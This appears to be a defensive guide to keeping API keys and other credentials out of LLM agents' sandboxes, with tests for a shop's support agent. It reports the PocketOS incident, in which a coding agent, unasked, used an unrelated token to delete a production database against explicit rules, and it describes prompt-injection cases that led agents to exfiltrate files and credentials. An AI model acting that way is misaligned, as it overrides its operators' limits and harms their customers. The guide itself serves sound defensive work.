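Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two systems that gave the agent its credentials directly. When prompts asked for an API key, both of those systems disclosed it every time, and CapSeal never did. None of the three leaked an SSH key or made an unauthorised request. The experiment therefore supports the claim that CapSeal hides API keys, but not the claim that the broker's checks prevent misuse, because the other two systems made no unauthorised requests either. The tests also used fixed prompts and scripts, whereas a real attacker would adapt. CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 to an SSH command, on a local setup with no model running.

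The main drawback is the work of defining every permitted operation and adapting tools that expect an ordinary connection. CapSeal also does not protect against an attacker with full control of the machine, who could read the broker's memory.

### Opaque handles in a programming language

*Turn* (Kizito, 2026) builds the separation into a programming language for agents. A Turn program that needs to use Stripe requests an identity and receives an opaque handle. The program can pass the handle to the network library but cannot print it, convert it to text or save it. When the program sends a web request, the Turn runtime looks up the real token and adds it to the header. An injected instruction to print the key would fail because the program does not have the key.

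Kizito tested this with a Stripe token. Displaying the handle produced only `<identity stripe>`, and the program's memory contained the provider's name but not the secret.

The real token is in an environment variable of the process that runs the program. A Python script or shell command started from that process could normally read it, so the protection covers only code written in Turn. Turn's standard library also has a module for reading environment variables, which requires its own handle. Kizito's tests do not cover whether a program with that handle could read the Stripe token. A team that adopted Turn would have to rewrite its agent in it and still isolate any code the model produced in other languages.

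### What the products keep out of the sandbox

Docker Sandboxes and Infisical's Agent Proxy both use a proxy to add keys to the agent's requests on the network. Docker runs its proxy on the user's computer and normally stores the keys in the operating system's keychain. Infisical's proxy fetches them from the secrets manager that Infisical sells. In the Stripe example in Infisical's *Agent Proxy*, the agent sends a request to `api.stripe.com` with a placeholder or no key, and the proxy adds the Stripe key under a rule for that domain.

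NVIDIA's OpenShell is harder to judge because it handles different keys in different ways. When the agent calls a model through the address `inference.local`, a router outside the sandbox removes any credential the agent supplied and adds the real one. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to manage API keys for AI agents* (2026), from March, says that the agent receives keys for other services, such as GitHub, as environment variables. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox injects credentials at the gateway level* (2026), from June, says that OpenShell does not pass keys in variables the agent can read directly, but also that it places each service's variables in the sandbox.

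Both pages conclude that agents never see real keys, but the details they give support this only for calls to models. In OpenShell, the shop's model key would be safe, but the agent might be able to read its Stripe key. An operator can test this by storing a fake key and printing the sandbox's environment variables.

| Product | Where the key is stored | What the sandbox receives | What to check |
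|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | Host's keychain, or a file on some Linux machines | Placeholder | Whether an agent package has turned on OAuth passthrough, which sends real tokens into the sandbox |
| Infisical Agent Proxy | Infisical's secrets manager | Placeholder or nothing | Whether every tool uses the proxy |
| OpenShell, model calls | Gateway | No usable key | Whether calls go through `inference.local` |
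| OpenShell, other services | Gateway | Environment variables, possibly with real keys | What the variables contain |
| Managed Agents, environment variables | Anthropic's vault | Placeholder | Which hosts may receive the key |
| OpenAI's hosted agents | OpenAI's vault | Placeholder | Whether the sandbox is OpenAI's own, since self-hosted ones don't get this protection |

### Connections that a web proxy cannot complete

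SSH has no web header to replace. Docker handles it with SSH agent forwarding, in which a host program called an SSH agent (not an LLM agent) keeps the private key and signs login challenges for the sandbox. Code in the sandbox can't copy the key, but it can request signatures. Jin and colleagues rejected this approach because a manipulated LLM agent could use the signing service in ways that are hard to limit. For git, the operator can avoid the problem by using HTTPS, and Managed Agents doesn't accept SSH addresses for repositories.

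Databases usually have their own protocols too, and often require the client to use the password in a calculation during login, so a placeholder would produce the wrong result. Infisical can issue short-lived database credentials, which limits how long a stolen one works. The shop could keep even those away from the agent by running a small tool outside the sandbox that holds the database password and looks up or updates one customer's record at a time. The agent would supply only a customer number.

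Requests that the client has to sign cause similar trouble. AWS, for example, requires a signature calculated from the request and a secret key, so a proxy can't just swap the key into a header afterwards. OpenAI advises developers to keep such a key in their own application and give the agent a tool that performs the operation. The proxy can also calculate the signature itself. Anthropic's setup guide for Claude Tag, another of its products, describes a credential type for AWS's signing method.

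Some programs also reject the proxy's certificate. A program with a pinned certificate accepts only the one its developer specified, regardless of the sandbox's trust settings. Others keep their own list of trusted authorities, which the operator has to update separately. Turning off certificate checks would get the program working, but the program would then accept a false certificate from anyone. Replacing the program or moving the operation outside the sandbox is safer.

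Other tools ignore proxy settings. Pluto Security found the proxy's address in ten environment variables in Managed Agents, because different programs read different names. When the researchers removed the variables, the sandbox still could not reach the internet directly, because it had no working name lookup and a firewall blocked the connections. A tool that ignores the settings therefore fails to connect instead of bypassing the proxy. If an operator sets the variables but has no firewall, programs can ignore them and connect directly.

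### When the proxy becomes the target

The agent must identify itself to the proxy, often with another bearer token. In Managed Agents, Pluto Security found one that any process in the sandbox could read. It lasted four hours and contained the organisation's ID and the list of hosts the sandbox could reach, which would help an attacker decide where to send stolen data. Pluto Security suggests replacing the token with a random identifier that reveals nothing. When the researchers tried the token from a second container, the proxy rejected it. Binding a token to one container makes a stolen copy useless elsewhere, though malicious code in the original sandbox can still use it.

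A proxy that serves many agents stores all their secrets in one place. Infisical recommends running it on a separate machine and making it reachable only from the agents' private network, because anyone who could reach a public proxy might use it to make authenticated requests. Each agent also needs its own identity and rules, or a support agent could use credentials meant for an accounting agent.

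The vault behind the proxy needs protection too. Anthropic encrypts the credentials in its vaults and requires a signed token to retrieve them. On Linux machines without a keychain, Docker saves secrets in an ordinary file that any program running under the user's account can read.

An operator can also keep fewer secrets in the vault. Claude Tag, for example, can connect to some systems without a stored key. When the agent's request matches an approved destination, Anthropic issues a signed identity token that expires after ten minutes. Someone who broke into the vault would then get fewer long-lived keys, though whoever controls the signing system could still create new tokens.

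### What Anthropic moved out of Claude Cowork's virtual machine

On a user's own computer, the operator also has to decide where the agent loop and its tools run. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs the model's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The user's credentials stay in the real computer's keychain. The virtual machine receives a limited token for each session, and revoking that token doesn't affect the user's login.

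At first, Cowork's whole agent loop ran inside the virtual machine. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, this had the advantage that no program outside could exempt a command from the sandbox, so neither an injected prompt nor a tired user could obtain an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host so that the agent could still respond and help diagnose the fault. It considers the effect on security minimal because the model's code still runs inside the virtual machine. That is reasonable for the code, but the loop also processes untrusted text, and a flaw in the loop could now affect the user's computer directly.

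Anthropic also moved local MCP servers onto the host. Inside the virtual machine they were hard to audit and sometimes broke after updates, and some needed to reach other programs on the computer, such as databases. Administrators now decide which servers to allow, as they would with any other software. Code in the virtual machine can't read a server's keys, but the server is no longer sandboxed, so a poorly written or malicious one can do more damage than before.

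The virtual machine held up in use, but a proxy Anthropic had written itself let an agent send files out through an approved domain. Anthropic advises caution with custom components, which is a good reason for the shop to choose an established proxy over writing one.

### Choosing a design

The shop will probably need several of these designs. An MCP proxy can hold the helpdesk and email tokens, and a small tool outside the sandbox can hold the database password. The harness can keep the model key if it also runs outside the sandbox. A network proxy is the quickest way to protect the payments key, but a broker is safer because it can accept refund requests and reject all others.

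| Design | What the agent holds | When to choose it | Main weakness or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access bound to a resource | An attached repository or folder | The task involves resources known in advance | Some versions may leave a token in the sandbox |
| Vault behind an MCP proxy | A tool, with a session token at most | The service has a trustworthy MCP server | Other users of the workspace may be able to use the credential |
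| Network proxy | A placeholder | Existing tools send a key over HTTPS | Fails with SSH, most databases, signed requests and pinned certificates |
| Sidecar | A local address | The operator already runs agents in containers and wants separate keys for each | Shares a kernel with the agent; each tool needs configuring |
| Broker | A handle for one kind of operation | The action moves money, or needs SSH or a signature | Someone must define every permitted operation |
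| Opaque handles | A value it cannot print or copy | The team is writing a new agent and controls all its code | Does not protect the token from code in other languages |

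## Testing that the secret cannot be read or sent elsewhere

The shop's vault, proxies and database tool should keep all five credentials out of the sandbox, but a configuration mistake can undo that while refunds still work normally. The operator therefore has to try reading the credentials from inside the sandbox and sending them to the wrong place. Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments on 27 September 2026 that can serve as a model for such tests. They tested Corvic Security Vault, their employer's product.

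### Four properties and sixteen probes

Corvic's vault keeps a record, called a connector, of each outside service's address and credential. It gives code in the sandbox only the connector's identifier. One experiment used a connector for GitHub, and the other used one for FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Kenney and colleagues set out four properties such a design should have.

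| Property | What they tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code in the sandbox cannot observe the credential | Searched environment variables, twelve common credential paths and folders for mounted secrets; inspected a request's headers before sending it | No credential found |
| The credential goes only to its own host | Called GitHub, three sites that repeat back the request they receive, and OpenAI's API | GitHub accepted the request; the other sites received no credential |
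| The sandbox has no cloud identity of its own | Asked the AWS and Google metadata services for a token | Both requests timed out after six seconds |
| The operator manages the credential's lifecycle centrally | No separate group of probes | No result reported |

The sixteen probes fell into seven groups. Five probes checked that the vault added the credential only for the right host. There were two probes each for environment variables, mounted files, disclosure to other sites, visibility to the calling code, and cloud metadata. The remaining probe checked that an authorised call worked. Kenney and colleagues wrote down the expected result of each probe beforehand, and all sixteen met the expected security outcome.

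The tests needed both positive and negative controls. For the positive control, a request that should succeed, code in the sandbox asked GitHub which account it was using, without supplying a credential, and GitHub returned an account. If the sandbox had no network connection, the leak tests would have found no leaks, but this request would have failed. The negative controls were requests that should carry no credential, such as requests to the sites that repeat back what they receive. A vault that added the GitHub token to every outgoing request would have passed the positive control but failed the negative ones.

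The call to FRED failed because the connector's settings put the key in the `Authorization` header, while FRED requires it as a query parameter in the web address. FRED returned a missing-key error. Kenney and colleagues scored a connector's function separately from its security, so this failure does not count against the sixteen security outcomes. No credential leaked, but the vault could not make the misconfigured connector work.

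The failure also weakens the FRED experiment as evidence. FRED's reply proves that the sandbox had network access, but not that the vault had added a key. Other sites might have received no key because the vault sent none at all. The GitHub experiment does not have this problem, because its positive control worked.

A company testing its own product has little influence over whether a particular probe finds a key, but it chooses which probes to run. Kenney and colleagues did not test redirects, DNS rebinding, OAuth token refresh, MCP session state, browser tools or a permitted service controlled by an attacker. They also did not repeat the probes to see whether the results varied.

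The full set of their expert risk ratings, out of 25, covers eight threats:

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong site | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |
| Over-privileged connector | 20 | 15 |
| Replay of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
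| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

The probes support the low scores for finding a credential in the sandbox or sending it to the wrong site. They provide no evidence about prompt injection, since none attacked an agent. Kenney and colleagues say running an established injection benchmark would be the most valuable next step.

### Redirects, changing addresses and failed lookups

A redirect is a reply that sends the caller to another address. If a tool in the sandbox follows the redirect, it sends only the placeholder to the new host, and the proxy checks its rules again. A redirect is more dangerous when a program that holds the real key follows it.

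OpenClaw, the agent framework in Maiti's audit, had this flaw. According to OSV's *GHSA-6mgf-v5j7-45cr* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, OpenClaw removed four well-known headers when a redirect led to another site. It kept the rest, including `X-Api-Key` and `Private-Token`, which often carry credentials. The developers fixed this by allowing only headers known to be harmless.

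Two other parts of OpenClaw had similar flaws. Media downloads forwarded the `Authorization` header, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-41345* (2026), and connections to MCP servers forwarded operator-configured headers, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-53840* (2026). An operator should therefore test every program that follows redirects, with every header that carries a key. To do this, the operator registers one test server with the proxy under a dummy key, makes it redirect to a second test server, and checks what the second receives.

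In a DNS rebinding attack, the attacker's domain name translates to a public network address when a program checks it, then to an internal address when the program connects. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a working draft, recommends checking the address at the moment of connection. Gondolin, an open-source sandbox, does this and rechecks every redirect. However, Earendil Works' *Gondolin Security Design* notes that reusing an open connection does not trigger a new check, so each test should start with a new connection.

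Syed also warns that browser tools may run with access to a person's browser profile. An agent with such a tool could use websites where that person is already signed in, even if the sandbox contains no keys. The browser test should open a site that requires a login and check that the agent is not signed in.

The operator also has to test whether code in the sandbox can obtain cloud credentials, even if the sandbox has no internet access. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that any code in an AgentCore virtual machine can obtain the credentials of the role assigned to that machine, whatever the network mode.

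The test should also request the metadata address directly, because programs often contact it without going through the proxy. Pluto Security (2026) found that the proxy settings in Managed Agents excluded the metadata address. A direct connection got no reply because the network outside the container blocked the traffic. The researchers had allowed only one host, but found that Anthropic had added six of its own infrastructure hosts. An operator should compare the hosts the sandbox can reach with the configured list.

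Finding a placeholder in the environment shows only that the secret isn't stored there, and other copies may exist. Deno's sandbox, for example, replaces keys with placeholders but allows connections to any host unless the operator restricts them to a list.

Varlock's proxy, like Docker's, can miss a key that the service returns. According to Varlock's *Credential proxy*, the proxy masks keys only in small, uncompressed text replies. The program in the sandbox can request compression, so the operator should test both compressed and uncompressed replies.

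The vault lookup can fail too. E2B, another sandbox provider, forwards a request without the credential header if its proxy cannot find the secret. No key leaks, but the request still reaches the service. The operator should delete a test entry from the vault and check that the refund tool reports an error instead of telling the customer that the money is on its way.

### Testing an agent that leaks only sometimes

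A script can run all these tests, but the operator also needs to see what the agent does when it receives a malicious ticket. The agent's reply is not a reliable indication of what it did. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to summarise web pages that contained hidden instructions. The agent sent data to the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs, and its final answer looked harmless in 95% of the successful attacks. It never contacted that server in 120 runs with ordinary pages.

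The high success rate is weak evidence about current agents, because Lan and colleagues used a small model and put the secret directly in its context. The result still shows why the operator should record network traffic. Some of the attacks split the secret across several requests, so searching for the complete key is not enough, and an unexpected destination is a better warning sign.

Chen and colleagues tested agent skills more thoroughly. They gave each skill a fake credential with a unique marker so they could trace any leak to its source. They ran each skill three times under each of two conditions and monitored network traffic, file changes and printed output.

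Three runs may be too few for the support agent. An attack that succeeds in 5% of runs has about a 28% chance of never succeeding in 25 runs. Attackers can also adapt. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in one benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts.

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious request during an internal exercise. Claude sent the contents of a local credentials file to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's defences in the model are meant to detect actions that depart from what the user wants, but here the request came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only controls in the environment could stop such an attack, by keeping the file out of the agent's reach and blocking the upload.

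The operator can test both barriers without relying on the model's behaviour. One script tries to read a dummy credentials file in the usual location, and another tries to upload a harmless file to an unapproved server. Both attempts should fail every time.

### An approved domain and another party's key

A list of approved domains can stop many leaks. When Lan and colleagues allowed only a few named domains, the agent still tried to contact the attacker's server in all 30 runs. The list blocked every attempt, but the server was clearly not on it.

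In the Claude Cowork leak that Anthropic disclosed in May 2026, the approved domain was `api.anthropic.com`, which Cowork had to reach to work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude used that key to upload other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy checked the destination and let the requests through. Anthropic does not name the outsiders who reported the flaw, but Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, credits PromptArmor with finding a leak that fits this description.

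Anthropic had treated the list as a filter on destinations. It now describes each entry as granting capabilities, because approving a domain permits every function available there. Approving the API for calls to the model had also permitted uploads to anyone's account. Stripe's API poses a similar risk for the shop. If the proxy accepted another merchant's key, a manipulated agent could write the shop's customer data into that merchant's account.

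Anthropic's fix uses a proxy inside the virtual machine to reject any request to Anthropic's API that doesn't carry the session's own token. The check has to happen there because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. The proxy also blocks headers that would make the server fetch data from elsewhere.

This prevents uploads to a stranger's account, but if a service lets users publish files, the agent could still publish them under the correct account.

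### What endpoint security software cannot see

Isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers to look for signs of an attack, but this software cannot inspect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. In May 2026, Anthropic offered event logs that administrators could retrieve afterwards, but acknowledged that the logs were not the same as live monitoring.

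Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says the endpoint software still cannot see inside. Cowork sessions now also run on Anthropic's servers by default, where no software on the employee's computer can reach them.

Administrators can recover some of the lost visibility. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes a live stream of events that a company can send to its own monitoring system. The stream records each tool call, its duration and whether it succeeded. Cowork sends nothing until an administrator configures a destination, and current versions leave out tool inputs by default. The stream might therefore show that the agent ran a command, but not which file the command read.

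Administrators can include those inputs for Cowork sessions started from the desktop app, but not from the web or a phone. The inputs may contain secrets, so including them creates another store that the operator has to protect and search. Error messages from the API are always included and sometimes repeat part of the request.

Even a complete log can mislead. Anthropic points out that after a manipulated agent has sent data out, the log may show only a successful, authorised API call. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from Australia's cyber security centre and five partner agencies, advises organisations to establish ongoing visibility and assurance. For the support agent, the proxy's log is a good starting point because code in the sandbox should not be able to change it. The shop can also set an alert for any attempt to use a dummy credential, since no legitimate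 task needs one.

### Tests for the support agent

The shop should run these tests with test accounts and dummy credentials that each contain a unique marker. It should repeat them whenever it changes the harness, the sandbox, the proxy or a tool. It should also store the malicious tickets carefully. After the credentials-file exercise, Anthropic staff shared the working prompt in Slack, then realised that some internal agents read Slack. They added a distinctive string to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

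| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Refund a test charge, read a test ticket, update a test customer and send a test email | All four work, although the sandbox holds no real credentials |
| Search the sandbox's environment variables, files, process list and git settings for the markers | Only placeholders appear |
| Inspect a Stripe request before it leaves the sandbox | It contains a placeholder or no key |
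| Send the payments placeholder to a test server outside the approved list | The proxy blocks the request |
| Call an approved site that should not receive the payments key | The site receives no real key |
| Make an approved test server redirect to another server, once for each header that carries a key | The second server receives no key |
| Change a test domain's address from public to internal between the check and the connection | The connection fails |
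| Request a cloud token through the proxy and directly | Neither request returns a token |
| Remove the proxy settings and try to connect to the internet | The connection fails |
| Send Stripe a request with another test account's key | The proxy rejects the request, and nothing appears in the other account |
| Save the placeholder in a refund note and read it back, with and without compression | The reply contains no real key |
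| Let the email access token expire, then send another message | The message goes out, and neither the new access token nor the refresh token appears in the sandbox |
| Open a staff website with the agent's browser tool, if it has one | The site asks for a login |
| Delete the payments test key from the vault and request a refund | The tool reports an error, and Stripe issues no refund |
| Disable the helpdesk test credential centrally | The next ticket request fails |
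| Submit each malicious test ticket at least 25 times, along with ordinary tickets | No marker or customer data reaches an unapproved destination or another party's account |
| Search the model's context, session log, proxy log and monitoring system for the markers, after planting one in a test log | The search finds only the planted marker |
| Try to use a dummy credential from inside the sandbox | The attempt fails, and the operator receives an alert that identifies the session |

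## Limiting what an agent can do with access it cannot see

The support agent can pass all of these tests and still refund the wrong customer, because the proxy adds the payments key to mistaken requests as well as correct ones. The operator therefore also has to limit what each credential permits, how long it lasts, how often it can be used, and which requests the proxy will complete.

### The PocketOS deletion

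PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Railway, a cloud hosting company, hosted the live production database that those companies relied on. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that database, according to AI Incident Database's *Railway API*.

The founder of PocketOS published an account the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, the disk that holds a service's data. It searched for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove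 web domains. The agent sent it to Railway with a single `volumeDelete` request, and Railway deleted the production volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

The next morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental companies had no record of them. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and Crane spent the day helping the rental companies rebuild their bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and confirmation emails.

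When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's project rules both forbade destructive commands that the user had not requested, but the agent sent the deletion request anyway.

Railway's account in a blog post (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*) matches Crane's on the request but differs on several other points.

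| Point | Crane's account | Railway's account |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Made for managing domains, with no warning that it could delete data | Had access to the whole account, the broadest level available |
| Narrower tokens | Did not exist; every token had full power | Existed, but the setup process did not make the choice obvious |
| Backups | Deleted along with the volume that held them | Looked unavailable in the dashboard; Railway also keeps disaster backups elsewhere |
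| Recovery | No answer after more than 30 hours | Railway recovered the database |

Both were partly right about the tokens. Railway's later guide, *Authenticating to Railway*, lists API tokens that give access to a whole account, one workspace, or one environment within one project. None restricts which operations it can be used for. A token for the staging environment could not have deleted the production volume. But if the web domains belonged to production, even the narrowest token that could manage them might also have been able to delete the database. On Railway's forum, mariocodesforfun had asked whether the API offered read-only access, and another user later requested it for work with AI agents.

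The dispute over recovery time is mostly about when to start counting. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that by 27 April Crane had announced that the data was back. In *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say that the restoration took 30 minutes once Cooper was involved. Crane had tagged Cooper in a public post within ten minutes of the deletion, so most of the delay came before Cooper got involved. Railway didn't say in its post which copy of the data it used.

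Railway has since changed the API to delay every deletion by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did. It now delays the deletion of backups too, and has promised to make it clearer what each token can access. It also recommends that agents connect through its MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, so Abdelwahab's claim that an agent connected this way cannot go rogue is too strong. Railway's later guide also recommends its command-line program for coding agents on a user's machine. That program saves a login session on the machine, where another agent might find it.

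A vault would have kept the token out of the file where the agent found it. But if a proxy had added the same token to all the agent's requests to Railway, the deletion would still have succeeded without the agent reading the token.

### Separate identities for reading and writing

The support agent mostly looks things up, so the shop can create two database accounts, one that only reads and another that can change a few fields, such as the refund status and the notes. It can do the same at Stripe with two restricted keys, one for reading charges and one for issuing refunds. The proxy or tool picks the account or key that matches the operation. During an incident, the shop can then disable the database account that makes changes and the Stripe key that issues refunds while the agent continues to answer questions.

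Anthropic writes that an operator can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can write to production. In a case similar to the PocketOS deletion, Antipov (2026) reported in July 2026, in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, that an agent running Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly wiped a finished season.

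Read access can also cause harm. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, gives the example of an agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends an email. A policy might permit each action separately, even though together they leak the file. An agent that can read every customer's record should not also be able to email any address.

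### Narrow scope

A credential can permit more than the purpose it was created for, as PocketOS found with its domain token. Even a carefully chosen scope may be too broad for an agent. Surapani and colleagues point out that an OAuth scope such as `email.send` does not specify who may receive the message or which task it belongs to. They recommend applying least privilege to the tools an agent can use, the arguments it can supply and the data it gets back. The support agent would then have no payout tool, and a customer lookup would return the order in question rather than the customer's whole history.

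*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard with similar limits for a gateway between agents and business software. The gateway must refuse every request that its rules do not explicitly allow. A tool appears in the agent's list only if the agent holds all the scopes the tool requires and no other policy forbids it. The gateway also determines which customer organisation a request concerns without relying on the agent, because a manipulated agent could supply another organisation's identifier.

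A credential's scope can also grow, or fail to shrink, without anyone changing the credential. If the helpdesk's MCP server gains a tool for deleting tickets, the support agent may be able to use it the same day. Surapani and colleagues recommend a new approval whenever the tools change. Restricting what staff can access may also leave tokens unaffected. According to Railway's documentation, turning on access groups, which limit the projects each person can see, does not change what a workspace token can reach.

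The operator should test each credential by trying a forbidden operation in a test account. The test has to check the body of the reply as well as the status code. Railway's API, for instance, answers an unauthorised request with a success status code and puts the error in the body.

### Short lifetimes and limits on the number of operations

A short token lifetime mainly protects against theft. Railway's OAuth access tokens expire after an hour, so a copy found in a log the next day is useless. Expiry does much less to limit an agent's own mistakes. If the support agent issued a $50 refund every two seconds, it would pay out $90,000 before a one-hour token expired. Surapani and colleagues add that a token may outlast its task or expire halfway through it.

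A limit on the number of operations works better against a runaway agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, recommends such limits because revocation may come late, especially after an agent has delegated its access to others. If the shop permits one refund per ticket, the same agent can pay out at most $50 on each ticket, however fast it works.

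The shop has to keep the count outside the sandbox and share it between all copies of the agent. Ten copies with separate counters could issue ten times as many refunds as intended. The proxy should also reserve a place in the count before forwarding a request, or two simultaneous requests might both pass the check.

### Binding a token to a service or a key

Unless its issuer restricts it, a stolen bearer token works at any service that trusts the issuer. Two OAuth standards can narrow this.

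*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how a program can trade one token for another. The harness might hold a token for all the shop's internal systems. Before looking up an order, it would exchange that token at the authorization server for one that only the order service accepts. If the order service leaked this second token, the token would not open the customer database. South notes that token exchange keeps policy in one place and makes revocation simpler, but that each exchange requires an extra request.

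The second standard, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), makes a stolen token useless without a matching private key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, describe the following process:

1. The program creates a private key and a matching public key. When it requests a token, it attaches a proof signed with the private key.
2. The authorization server issues a token that is tied to the public key.
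3. For every later request, the program signs a new proof containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
4. The receiving service checks the signature, the key and these details, and refuses the request if any of them is wrong.

An attack on Railway in October 2026 shows why bound tokens could be useful. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) write in *Incident Report* that an intruder decrypted customers' stored variables in up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. According to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*, stolen keys were then used for roughly $740,000 of unauthorised AI use. If the tokens had been bound, the intruder would also have needed the private keys. Binding would not have protected customers who stored their private keys in the same variables, so the private key should be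 kept somewhere that never releases it.

DPoP does not stop the agent from misusing its own access. The proof covers the method and address of a request but not its body, where the refund amount usually is. If a payments service used DPoP, a proof would be as valid for a $1,000 refund as for a $10 one. Fett and colleagues also warn that malicious code inside the program can use the private key to sign its own requests. It can also sign proofs dated in the future and send them elsewhere, unless the service requires each proof to include a recent value from the service.

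### Rules at the proxy

Since the token does not settle the amount or the recipient, the proxy or a broker has to check them. For the support agent, the rules might cover four parts of a request:

| Part | Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Read charges; create refunds | Changing or deleting other records |
| Path | Only the addresses for charges and refunds | Triggering payouts |
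| Amount | Must be present and within a limit | Large refunds |
| Recipient | The charge belongs to the ticket's customer; email goes to the address on file | Paying or writing to somebody else |

To protect PocketOS, the proxy would have had to read the body of each request and allow only specified operations. Rules on method and path would not have been enough, because Railway's API receives every operation at one address and uses the same method for listing projects as for deleting a volume.

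A rule can also fail when a value is missing. Stripe's refund request needs only a charge ID and refunds the full charge if no amount is given, so a proxy that checked the amount only when one was present would allow a full refund of any size.

A rule must rely on facts that the agent cannot change. Surapani and colleagues warn about access decisions based on information from the model they are meant to control. The support agent can update customer records. If those updates can include the email address, the agent could replace a customer's address with an attacker's and then send the attacker a message that the email rule allows. The shop should keep the email address field out of the agent's update tool.

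According to Surapani and colleagues, a check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass than a check at the service, which often has only the credential and the request to go on. The shop can use both, with the harness passing the ticket number to the proxy and Stripe enforcing the restricted key's limits.

### Whose identity the agent should use

People who run agents disagree about whether an agent should have its own identity or borrow its user's. Borrowing is simple because the agent automatically gets its user's access, and nobody has to create or manage another account. Railway's ordinary tokens inherit the user's permissions in this way, according to the reply on its forum.

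South argues against letting an agent use a user's credentials. Services record the agent's actions as the user's, so an investigator cannot tell whether the user or the agent deleted a file. The agent can also do everything the user can, most of which is irrelevant to the task. HYPR's agent had this kind of access when it used an engineer's AWS login during design work.

A separate identity solves those problems but can create a confused deputy. Suppose the shop gives an internal agent access to payroll and lets all staff ask it questions. A shop assistant could then learn a manager's salary, because the payroll system checks the agent's permissions, not the assistant's. South advises keeping an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who receive its output. This is difficult when people with different permissions share an agent, and South found no popular protocol that supports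 it.

South prefers delegation, in which a token names both the user who granted the authority and the agent using it. Token exchange supports this. According to the identity company Descope, a program gets a token that impersonates the user if it submits only the user's token, but it can get one that names both if it also submits the agent's. Railway's OAuth login shows how delegation can limit access. The user chooses which projects to share, and an application that requests a higher role than the user's does not receive it.

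| | User's identity | Agent's own identity | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | The log shows only the user | The log shows the agent, but perhaps not who asked | The log can show both |
| Least privilege | Agent gets all the user's access | Operator can grant only what the job requires, but the agent may exceed a particular user's rights | Can be limited to what the user has and the task requires |
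| Revocation | May lock out the user as well | Operator can disable the agent alone, though this stops it for everyone | Operator can withdraw one user's grant to one agent |

Delegation looks best on all three counts, but services do not yet support it consistently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, April 2026) proposed a common format because existing standards let systems represent the agent in different ways. Anthropic has not settled on an approach for its own products and expects that it may use a blend.

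For ordinary tickets, the support agent should use its own identity, because customers have no accounts in the shop's payment system that it could act through. The proxy should log the ticket and customer with every request. If a member of staff uses the agent to make an exceptional refund, delegation would be better, so that the refund stays within that person's limit and the log contains the names of both the person and the agent.

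### What human approval can and cannot do

After the deletion, Crane called for services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. One of Crane's suggestions, typing the name of the volume, would not meet that standard because an agent can type. A message to the owner's phone would meet it if the agent cannot access the phone.

Approval also depends on people paying attention. Claude Code originally asked before every write, shell command and network connection. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention as the number grew. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. But someone who has just approved dozens of harmless commands is less likely to notice a dangerous one.

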